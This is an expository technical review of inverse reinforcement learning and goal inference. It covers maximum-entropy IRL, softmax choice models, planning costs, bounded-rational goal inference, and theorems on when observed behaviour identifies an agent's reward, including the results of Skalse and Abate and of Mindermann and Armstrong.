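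Enumeration becomes impractical when preferences involve many considerations. A driver may care about speed limits, left turns, the number of lanes and much else. With 22 such considerations and only ten possible weights for each, there are $10^{22}$ hypotheses.

### Climbing towards the best fit

With that many possibilities, an observer can start from one guess about the weights and improve it step by step. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route $\zeta$ by its *feature counts* $f_\zeta$, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns. The reward for a route is $\theta^\top f_\zeta$, the sum of the counts, each multiplied by its weight. The observer wants to find the weights $\theta$.

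Suppose the observer knows only the average feature counts of the recorded trips. Many different probability distributions over routes would produce the same averages. The method takes the one with the highest entropy, the one that favours no route more than the averages require. That distribution has the form

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ adds up the numerator over all routes. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. The weights that match the averages are also the ones that make the recorded trips most probable. To find them, the observer follows the gradient of the log-likelihood:

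$$\nabla_\theta \log L = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the average feature count in the data and the sum is the average the model predicts. If the recorded trips contain four miles of interstate on average and the model predicts three, the weight on interstate miles should go up.

The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can compute that sum by listing them. The algorithm gets round this as follows:

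1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Work backwards from the destination, recording at each road segment the combined exponentiated reward of all the ways to continue from there.
3. Turn these totals into a probability for each turn at each junction.
4. Work forwards from the start of the trip to find how often a driver with those probabilities would use each segment.
5. Compare the resulting feature counts with the recorded ones, adjust the weights and repeat.

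When each action always has the same result, as on a road map, this climb reaches the best fit without getting stuck at a lesser one, although different rewards may fit equally well. When results are uncertain, the 2008 formula is only an approximation because it counts the world's randomness as part of the entropy. Rawat and Rust explain that this makes the modelled agent too fond of risk. The 2010 version removes this bias by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

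Ziebart and colleagues had satellite-positioning records of more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on 7,403 others, giving the model each trip's start and destination:

| Method | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
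| Fastest route | 72% | 43% |
| Softmax over single actions | 77% | 50% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 79% | 53% |

Much of this accuracy comes from knowing that taxi drivers take quick routes, and the learned preferences add about six percentage points to the share of distance predicted. The lead over softmax applied to single actions is small but statistically significant. Both methods use the same kind of exponential formula, but they value the future differently because of where the formula comes from.

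### How two fields arrived at the same formula

Economists derive softmax choice from hidden terms in the agent's reward, while IRL researchers often derive it from an entropy term. In the economists' version, the agent chooses the action with the highest $Q(a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a hidden Gumbel term with mean zero and scale $\sigma$, drawn independently for each action. The difference between two such terms has a logistic distribution, so the probability that one action beats another is an S-shaped function of the difference in their values. This function is the softmax rule with $\beta = 1/\sigma$. The argument extends to any number of actions.

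In the entropy version, the agent picks a set of probabilities $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(a) \;-\; \sigma \sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$$

The second part is $\sigma$ times the entropy. At the maximum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so $Q(a) - \sigma \log \pi(a)$ must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives $\pi(a) \propto \exp(Q(a)/\sigma)$, which is softmax again.

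The two assumptions agree because the entropy term is as large, on average, as the hidden terms it replaces. An agent takes an unattractive action only when that action's hidden term happens to be large. With Gumbel draws, the hidden term for $a$ averages exactly $-\sigma \log \pi(a)$ over the occasions when the agent chooses $a$. Averaging this over all choices gives $\sigma$ times the entropy.

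With $\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma$ is 2, and the woman who prefers A and knows it is open, for example, goes to B on 12% of days. On those days, the hidden term for B averages about 4.25, enough to offset B being worse by 4. On the days she goes to A, the hidden term for A averages only 0.25.

The maximum-entropy method for the taxi drivers needs neither hidden terms nor a liking for variety, because it uses entropy to avoid assuming more than the data show. Rawat and Rust also cite Matejka and McKay (2015), who derive softmax from the cost of learning about the options, but only for one-off choices.

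In both derivations, the value of a state includes the hidden terms or entropy still to come, so a state with more options has a higher value. This explains the difference between the two taxi models. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road and split later. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. Softmax over single actions, which values each road by the best route it leads to, gives the route that starts on its own road 50% and the other two 25% each.

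The second result is not always a defect, although they treat it as one on the grounds that equally good routes should be equally likely. If the two routes split only to pass on either side of a car park, few drivers would take the shared road more often because of the split. The maximum-entropy model would still raise that road's probability from a half to two thirds. Independent hidden terms are a poor assumption for nearly identical options.

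### Why repeated planning is the bottleneck

All these methods put one loop inside another. The outer loop tries different rewards, and for each reward the inner loop solves the agent's planning problem to find how likely the recorded behaviour would be. Rust's 1987 study of bus engines used this structure. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the approach as statistically right but hard to carry out.

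A standard way to solve the inner problem is *value iteration*, which applies the planning recursion to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. Cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes up to 66 sweeps with a discount factor of 0.9, and nearly 700 with 0.99. The number of states matters even more. If the observer divides each quantity that describes the state into ten levels, three quantities give 1,000 states and six give a million. Each sweep may have to consider transitions between every pair of states, so the work per sweep can grow a millionfold.

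Inference can be slow even on small problems. In CartPole, a standard test problem, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and four numbers describe the state. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a maximum-likelihood method took about 510 seconds per reward update on CartPole. At that speed, a hundred updates would take about 14 hours.

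In 1993, economists found a way to avoid most of the planning, as Rawat and Rust describe. The observer estimates $\pi(a \mid s)$ from how often the agent chose each action in each state. The identity from the previous section then gives the average hidden term as $-\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The observer can now calculate what each state is worth to someone who acts with these probabilities, without searching for the best policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ features, this takes $K+1$ systems of linear equations, solved once before the search over weights begins. However, frequencies are unreliable for states that seldom occur in the data, and the errors carry over into the estimated reward. A later method reduces these errors by alternating between updating the reward and updating the choice probabilities.

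Other shortcuts stop the inner loop early or restructure it. *Guided cost learning*, a 2016 method for robots, runs only a few steps of planning before each change to the reward. Rawat and Rust report that Oğuz and Bray (2026) removed the inner loop from economists' models and made estimation up to a thousand times faster.

An assistant that has to help someone while they are still acting has little time to plan. Zhang and colleagues move the planning to an earlier stage by training a language model to propose goals and their probabilities directly. In their grid-world tasks, a planner scores the proposals during training, and the trained model then produces them in a single pass.

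### Planning only as far as the agent has

Another way to save work is to assume that the agent doesn't plan everything in advance either. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a while, forms a partial plan towards some promising state, carries it out and searches again. The length of each search is random, with medium lengths the most common. The search itself is also slightly random, so it sometimes explores less promising options.

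Their algorithm, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, tracks a set of guesses called particles. Each particle combines a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw the particles' goals from the prior. The main tests used ten particles per goal.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether each particle's plan covers this moment. If it doesn't, run a short search to extend it.
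3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation under its plan.
4. If a few particles have taken most of the weight, replace the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. The algorithm can also propose new goals or redo a plan from around the point where it stopped matching the agent's behaviour.
5. Add up the weights for each goal to get the posterior.

Most plans already cover the next step, so at any moment the algorithm has little planning to do.

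The observer can recognise a goal the agent never reaches, because its model of the agent allows for bad planning. In one test, an agent moves through a maze where each key opens one door and then disappears. The agent wants a blue gem behind two doors. It should first collect two keys from the bottom of the maze, but it uses its first key straight away to get closer to the gem and gets stuck. When the agent picks up that key, three gems are still plausible goals. The algorithm eliminates the red gem when the agent walks past the door leading to it, and settles on blue when the agent opens the first door on the way there. Some earlier methods for recognising plans assume that the goal is always achievable, so they can't account for such a run.

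Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with Bayesian IRL, which used value iteration to compute a softmax policy for every goal in advance. Because value iteration often failed to finish in the larger domains, they added an "oracle" version that knew beforehand which states the agent would visit. No real observer could have this information. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the run, with the average computing time per step in brackets:

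| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Bayesian IRL | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7 s) |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6 s) |

Scores of 33% with three goals and 5% with twenty are no better than guessing. The ordinary version of Bayesian IRL did badly there because it couldn't finish its planning, so these comparisons provide little evidence about whether softmax is a worse model of the agent. The oracle version was more accurate than the new algorithm on all four tasks by this point. But the new algorithm recognised goals sooner in the maze, where it was right 74% of the time after a quarter of the run, compared with 44% for the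 oracle.

The agents in these tests either planned perfectly or followed the same model that the algorithm assumes, so the researchers also tried other kinds of agents. When agents gave up searching much sooner than the algorithm assumes, accuracy fell from 73% to 53% in the maze and from 87% to 70% with the blocks. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, because agents that search so little behave more randomly. For runs by five people, the algorithm was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks.

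A separate pilot study asked eight people to infer the goals in ten maze runs, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the algorithm's and 0.51 with the oracle's. In one run, the agent headed one way and then turned back for a second key. People and the algorithm switched to a new goal, while the oracle kept giving the old goal a high probability. The oracle assumes softmax noise, under which an agent may well undo its own steps for no reason, so it treats turning back as weak evidence of a new goal. Eight people is a small sample, but this difference between the algorithm and the oracle follows from the models themselves.

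The algorithm chooses from a fixed list of goals, but people's goals are far more varied. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) lets robots infer a wider range of goals by representing a demonstrator's intention as a short computer program, which can specify subgoals, their order and limits on where things should go.

### Planners with no computable likelihood

Some planners make thousands of random choices internally, and nobody can calculate the probability that they would produce a given path. Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, show that an observer can still infer an agent's goal with such a planner by running it repeatedly. The observer starts with one goal and one simulated path to it. In each round, they propose another goal, run the planner to get a path, and compare both paths with the agent's measured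 positions. If the new path fits better, they switch to the new goal and path. If it fits worse, they switch with a probability that falls as the fit gets worse. Over many rounds, the share of rounds spent on each goal approaches its posterior probability. The planner's path probabilities cancel out of the switching rule, so the observer never has to compute them.

They applied this to a simulated drone flying near an enclosure with an entrance at the bottom. The drone didn't use this entrance, which made a goal inside unlikely, since a drone heading there would have gone straight in. The researchers then blocked the entrance on the map but kept the recorded path the same. A goal inside became fairly probable, because the path was no longer a detour.

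### Inferring the past from a single snapshot

Sometimes an observer sees no actions at all, only where someone is at one moment. To infer where she is going, they have to consider where she may have come from. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, compute the probability of seeing an agent in state $x$, if its goal is $g$, as

$$P(x \mid g) = \sum_{\zeta \text{ through } x} \frac{P(\zeta \mid g)}{|\zeta|}$$

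The sum covers every path $\zeta$ that passes through $x$, from any possible starting point to the goal. The probability of each path comes from softmax choice. Dividing by the path's length $|\zeta|$ reflects the assumption that the snapshot was equally likely to be taken at any point along the path.

The simplest method simulates complete journeys and discards those that miss $x$, which is almost all of them. An earlier study needed more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal on a grid of just 49 squares.

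Chandra and colleagues start from $x$ instead. They simulate one path forwards to the goal and another backwards in time, choosing earlier states from which a move to the current one would have made sense. The backward path has a small chance of stopping at each step, and they correct the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. They borrowed these techniques from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because few rays from a lamp reach it. A planner that works backwards from the goal computes path costs as they are needed, so the observer doesn't have to solve the whole grid first.

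The researchers describe the estimates from ten samples per goal as nearly converged, which is fair for the simple grids. There, the estimates differed from those based on 1,000 samples by 0.03 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In a puzzle where someone left before finishing a word in letter blocks, the difference was still 0.36. Discarding failed journeys gave a much larger difference of 0.99. In experiments with 200 people each, the method's inferences correlated strongly with the participants' inferences on the grids, mazes with keys and blocks.

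The same calculation can recover beliefs. In one example, a student can see a Korean food truck near home but can't see which truck is parked behind a wall. The hidden truck is Lebanese. A snapshot shows the student beside the wall, heading south towards the Korean truck. The method infers that the student has already looked behind the wall, was hoping for Mexican food, and has settled for Korean. If the student is heading north instead, it infers that they probably don't know what is behind the wall and like Korean food least. It also gives some probability to the student knowing about the Lebanese truck and wanting it, or wrongly expecting a Mexican one. The researchers collected no human judgements for this example.

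## Mathematical results on what behaviour can reveal

More observations make an observer surer of the agent's policy, but not necessarily of its reward. To separate the two problems, theorists assume that the observer already knows the policy exactly, as if from unlimited observation, and work out which rewards could have produced it. More data of the same kind cannot narrow that set further.

### Many rewards fit the same softmax policy

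Suppose the agent is a softmax chooser, and the observer knows its $\beta$, its discount factor and its world model $p_A$. If the value of a state includes the hidden terms or entropy still to come, then $V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, and the softmax rule simplifies to

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a) - V(s)]\big)$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a|s)$. But $Q(s,a)$ is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives

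$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p_A(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

The observer can calculate the first term from the policy, but the policy doesn't determine $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that every function $V$ gives a different set of rewards under which a softmax chooser would behave exactly as observed. Substituting any $V$ into the formula confirms this. The value of action $a$ is then $V(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a|s)$. Combining the values of all the actions gives $V(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)$, which equals $V(s)$ because the probabilities sum to 1.

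Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. In a town with 100 states and 4 actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the fourth probability in each state follows from the other three. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each state.

Suppose a woman leaves her office, walks to café A or café B, drinks a coffee there and is done for the day. She goes to B on 73% of days, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. All of these accounts fit her behaviour perfectly:

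| Coffee at B compared with A | Walk to B compared with A |
|---|---|
| 10 better | 8 worse |
| Equally good | 1 better |
| 10 worse | 10 better |

Her choices reveal only that the advantage of the walk plus 0.9 times the advantage of the coffee equals 1, which is true in every row. If both cafés began delivering to her office, she would nearly always order from B according to the first account, and from A according to the third.

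The ambiguity does no harm as long as nothing changes. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order exactly when a combination of three operations turns one into the other. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second, *potential shaping*, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. After discounting, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. The third, *redistribution*, changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their expected value the same.

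Choosing a different $V$ in the formula above is potential shaping. Redistribution is possible only when the reward can also depend on the next state, as it can in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Softmax behaviour determines the reward up to these two transformations, so any reward that fits the behaviour ranks policies correctly in the environment where the behaviour was recorded.

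An agent that always takes the best action reveals much less about its reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any such agent, because every action is then equally good. So does a reward that gives any positive amount for the action the agent takes in each state and nothing for the others.

Economists usually determine $V$ by assumption, for example by setting the reward for one action, such as doing nothing, to zero in every state. Cao and colleagues point out that some IRL methods make the stronger, unstated assumption that $V$ is the same in every state. The reward is then the logarithm of the policy plus a constant, as if the agent wanted each action for its own sake and never looked ahead.

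### What a wrong world model does to the inferred reward

The same formula shows what happens when the observer's model, $p_O$, differs from the agent's. With the policy and $V$ held fixed, subtracting the true reward from the inferred one leaves

$$r_{\text{inferred}}(s,a) - r(s,a) = \gamma\left[\sum_{s'}p_A(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - \sum_{s'}p_O(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\right]$$

The error is the discount factor times the difference between the agent's and the observer's expected values of the next state.

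In the earlier two-step example, arriving at the farther café was worth 12 with no queue and 5 with one. The woman put the chance of a queue at 20%, so she expected 10.6. An observer who puts it at 40% expects 9.2. The observer therefore infers that the walk's reward is $-3.74$ when it is $-5$, which is too high by $0.9 \times 1.4 = 1.26$.

If she wrongly believes that a café is closed, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose being at the café is worth 4 to her if it is open and nothing if it is closed. An observer who knows it is open, and assumes she does too, will add a penalty of 3.6 for going there and interpret that penalty as dislike.

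The inferred reward still reproduces her behaviour perfectly, so a good fit gives the observer no warning.

The error is at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any event, times the gap between the highest and lowest values of $V$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if the probabilities never differ by more than five percentage points and the values span 10, the error is at most 0.45. If one possible state is a fatal accident worth −10,000, the same difference in probabilities can produce an error of about 450.

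Choosing a different $V$ seldom repairs the damage. To recover the true reward with the wrong model, the observer would need a function $V'$ that satisfies

$$V'(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p_O(s'|s,a)\,V'(s') = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p_A(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

for every state and action. This is one equation for each state and action, with only one unknown for each state, so there is usually no solution. The alternative is to infer the agent's mistaken beliefs along with its reward, as several experiments on simulated agents attempt.

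### How a second environment narrows the set

Suppose the woman has a friend with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5, so the friend cares less about the coffee at the end of the walk. The three accounts in the table now make different predictions. The friend would go to B on 5% of days under the first, 73% under the second and 99% under the third.

Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose an observer knows the policies of two softmax choosers who have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each policy gives a formula for the reward, and setting the two formulas equal produces an equation for every state and action, with two unknowns for each state. If the environments differ enough, the solution is unique apart from a constant added to every reward, which never affects behaviour. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments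 *value-distinguishing*.

Two discount factors are not always enough to determine the reward. The woman and her friend always have exactly one coffee, so their choices can't show whether they enjoy both coffees or neither. If they could also stay in the office, their choices would show this. In general, the available actions must have sufficiently varied effects. In practice, when the environments are nearly identical, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

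Other assumptions can take the place of a second environment. One is that the agent faces a deadline and its rewards don't change as the deadline approaches. The agent has less and less time left, so watching how its choices change is a little like watching agents with different discount factors. Another assumption is that rewards depend only on the state. If the result of each action is certain, the observer can then compare the values of any two states that the agent can choose between. The observer can then identify the reward, apart from a constant, exactly when a chain of such comparisons connects all the states. The observer can partly test the assumption that rewards depend only on the state, since many policies don't fit any reward of that form.

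*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies experts who share a reward but differ in their transition probabilities and discount factors. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an observer who can choose the environments can recover a reward over $d$ states to within $\epsilon$ by watching the agent in a number of environments that grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$. It also gives a method for observers with a limited choice of environments and few demonstrations.

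All these results assume that the agent's reward and way of planning stay the same while its surroundings change. They also assume that the observer knows what the agent believes in each environment. If the city opens a new passage and the woman doesn't hear of it, she still plans as if she were in the old environment, so her walks add no new equations.

### Any policy fits any reward if the planner is unknown

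So far the observer has known how the agent plans. Mindermann and Armstrong drop that assumption and treat the planner as an unknown function $f$ that takes a reward and returns a policy. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and looks for a planner $f$ and a reward $r$ such that $f(r) = \pi$.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: let $f$ be the planner that ignores its reward and always returns $\pi$. They then describe three *degenerate pairs*, which fit every policy while explaining nothing:

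| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and walks to the café anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for the rest | She wants to take each step for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for the rest | She hates each step she takes and always does what she hates most |

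Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. The woman may like the farther café's coffee and plan well to get it, or she may hate that coffee and plan equally well to get what she hates. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because her policy already covers what she would do in every situation, and all of these pairs of preferences and planning methods reproduce it.

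An assistant that chose the wrong pair could do a lot of harm. Using an earlier theorem on corrupted reward signals, Mindermann and Armstrong show that whatever the assistant does, there is a reward consistent with the observed behaviour under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations, and the paper's main contribution is to show why that fails here. It measures the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argues as follows:

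1. Anyone with a program for a planner and a reward can get the policy by running one on the other. This takes little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few more lines of code. All three are therefore close to the minimum.
3. Turning a pair into its mirror image takes two minus signs, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

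These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair, but only if they already knew which pair that was. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that sensible pairs are considerably more complex than degenerate ones, though they offer this as a conjecture because a precise definition of "sensible" would itself come close to solving the problem. A sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is and explain the differences, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, so the policy alone doesn't settle which account is sensible.

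If the conjecture is right, an observer who favours simplicity will favour the wrong answers. When each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior probability, a pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely, and no behaviour can make up the difference. The case against simplicity holds even without the conjecture, because an observer who can't tell a preference from its opposite can't help.

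Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument without theorems in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after making any series of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and argues that nobody knows how to solve it.

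His reason is that human behaviour includes mistakes. A program that only predicts people can reproduce their mistakes, but one meant to help them do better than they would alone has to distinguish mistakes from other actions, which requires a model of how people go wrong. More data improves the predictions but does not provide that model. Even a complete table would not show whether the woman's occasional stops at the corner café were passing wants or mistakes.

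### Ways to separate preferences from mistakes

Mindermann and Armstrong think the task may still be possible, because people often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes. Since behaviour alone can't justify those judgements, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The paper calls these *normative assumptions* and proposes looking for the smallest set that would let an observer infer the rest from data.

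Softmax choice with a positive $\beta$ is one such assumption. It rules out the mirror image because it requires the agent to choose better actions more often than worse ones. But it is too strong, because it treats every mistake as random, and people repeat many of their mistakes. A less rigid approach starts with a softmax planner and lets a neural network adjust it to fit an agent with systematic biases. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a promising first try, but Skalse and Abate report that the researchers who tested it ran into significant practical difficulties.

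One could also assume that people make the best use of limited time and brainpower, in which case many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. Mindermann and Armstrong object that it seems extremely difficult to work out which shortcuts would have been sensible, and in which past environments. They also reject the premise that people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they consider plainly false.

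Evidence from inside the agent could help too. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his is even stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These goals are opposites, but either one would explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low.

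The observer would still have to know what the program's variables represent, and nobody can yet read a person's brain that way. In practice, people would watch Alice play other hands, including some where she knows what Bob is holding. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that anyone who interprets those hands already relies on normative assumptions. Asking Alice what she wants helps but doesn't remove the difficulty, because people's reports of their own values can depend on something as minor as the order of the questions.

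A third option is to allow only a narrow class of planners. Kim and colleagues specify how people plan because multiple planner–reward pairs can explain the same behaviour. In their model of pedestrians, every planner pursues the same reward and adds it up explicitly over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, with a learned estimate for whatever comes later. The mix of depths can vary with the situation. The model excludes planners that ignore their reward or seek the worst outcome. It also leaves potential shaping out of the reward, so that estimates of the distant future belong to the planner. The data did not determine this division between planner and reward, and a different division could give a different reward for the same pedestrian.

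### How small errors in the assumed planner affect the reward

Restricting the class of planners helps only if the restricted class is close enough to how people plan. People's recorded behaviour differs detectably from the behaviour that the standard planners generate, so some misspecification is certain. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much error in the inferred reward a small misspecification can cause.

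They suppose that the agent's true planner is $g$ and its true reward is $r^*$. The observer assumes planner $f$ and, with unlimited data, finds some reward $r_h$ for which $f(r_h) = g(r^*)$. They then ask how far $r_h$ can be from $r^*$.

Ordinary numerical distance is a poor measure of how much the preferences expressed by two reward functions differ. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the preferences the same, and reversing a very weak preference barely changes the numbers. Skalse and Abate therefore standardise each reward function before comparing them. They use potential shaping and redistribution to make its numbers as small as possible, then rescale it to length 1. Their measure is half the distance between the two standardised reward functions, which is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites. They describe 0.5 as a very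 large distance.

A wrong value of $\beta$ does no harm on this measure. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward produces the same behaviour, so the observer gets the scale wrong and the ranking right. Their other results are much less encouraging:

- If the observer's estimate of the policy is off by any amount, however small, there is no guarantee that the distance will be below 1.
- If the discount factor is off by any amount, there is no guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5.
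- If the transition model is off by any amount, there is again no guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5, except in the trivial case where the models agree.

The result about policies comes from agents that are almost indifferent between their options. With $\beta = 1$, someone who prefers café B by 0.02 goes there 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers A by the same amount goes to B 49.5% of the time. The standardised distance between their preferences is 1, because they are opposites and the distance ignores how strong they are. An observer would need tens of thousands of walks to tell the two people apart reliably, but confusing them would do little harm, because each loses almost nothing if an assistant picks the wrong café.

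The other two results rely on very large rewards that cancel out. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 receives a reward of −900 on entering a state and +1,000 one step later. For this agent the two rewards cancel out exactly, so they don't affect its choices. With a discount factor of 0.91, they would add up to a gain of 10. An observer who assumes 0.91 can't recover the agent's true reward function, because an agent with that function and a discount factor of 0.91 would pursue the gain.

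A fair bet does the same for the transition model. If the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of winning 1,000 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000, it has no reason to take the bet or avoid it. An observer who puts the chance of winning at 51% thinks the bet is worth 20 and has to explain why the agent doesn't seek it out.

These are worst cases, and the theorems don't show that small errors usually do this much damage. The earlier bound on transition errors suggests that they would only when the values of different states are very far apart compared with the rewards that normally drive the agent's choices. An observer who could rule out enormous deposits and bets would get a better guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards for this reason, but warn that the set must contain the true reward. They also cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues in which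 misspecified planners led to large errors that shrank as the planner became more accurate.

The results don't settle how serious misspecification is when inferring people's preferences. Many people discount the future hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays, and Skalse and Abate list as an open question whether a similar theorem holds for such agents. The theorems do show that a nearly correct planner does not guarantee a nearly correct reward.

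### Watching an agent that is still learning

All the results above concern a fixed policy. Someone who has just moved to a new town will try several cafés before settling on one, and an observer who treats those early visits as considered choices will misjudge her tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what is good. The observer sees the learner's choices but not the reward that the learner sees after each one.

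One kind of learner they consider is a *no-regret* learner. When there is only one state, its regret after $T$ choices is

$$\text{Regret}_T = T\,r(a^*) - \big(r(a_1) + r(a_2) + \dots + r(a_T)\big)$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action, so the regret is how much more the learner would have earned by taking it every time. A no-regret learner may make many mistakes, but its average regret per choice shrinks towards zero.

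An observer who never sees a reward can do nearly as well as such a learner by always guessing that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's regret. With several states, the observer remembers the latest choice in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

But the observer can't always recover how good the other options are, because a learner who finds the best option quickly may reveal very little about the rest. Suppose the woman goes to café A every day from the start. She has no regret if A is worth 1 and every other café is worth nothing, or if all the cafés are equally good. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one of them, however long the observer watches.

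A softmax learner reveals more, because it never completely stops choosing the alternatives. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \hat r_t(a))$, where $\hat r_t$ is its current estimate of the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that these estimates approach the true reward quickly enough for the average error to go to zero. The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each action, which gives a frequency $\hat\pi_t(a)$, and estimates

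$$r_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\hat\pi_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}\log\hat\pi_t(a')\right) + \frac{\sigma}{|A|}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\sigma$ is the sum of the rewards, which the observer has to fix in advance because adding a constant to every reward would not change the choices. Suppose the woman has gone to three cafés on 60%, 30% and 10% of days respectively, with $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0$. The estimated rewards are about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96.

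The early visits distort these frequencies, but their effect shrinks as the record grows. If the learner's total error over $T$ choices grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, like $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so the observer's average error still goes to zero. The proof counts errors only after the learner has tried every action at least once, and the bound becomes much looser when some action is very rare. The proof also requires the observer to know $\beta$.

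With several states, the same method recovers the action values, $Q(s,a)$, rather than the rewards. The observer also has to fix the sum of the action values in each state, which leaves one free number per state, like the function $V$ at the start of this section. To get rewards from action values, the observer must fix those numbers and know the learner's world model.

The table shows which results they prove and which they leave as conjectures. The same entries apply with one state or several, except that with several states the last column refers to action values:

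| Learner | Best action | Softmax choice probabilities | Sizes of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Proved possible | Proved impossible in general | Proved impossible in general |
| Converging softmax | Would follow from the conjecture | Conjectured possible | Proved possible, once the sum is fixed |

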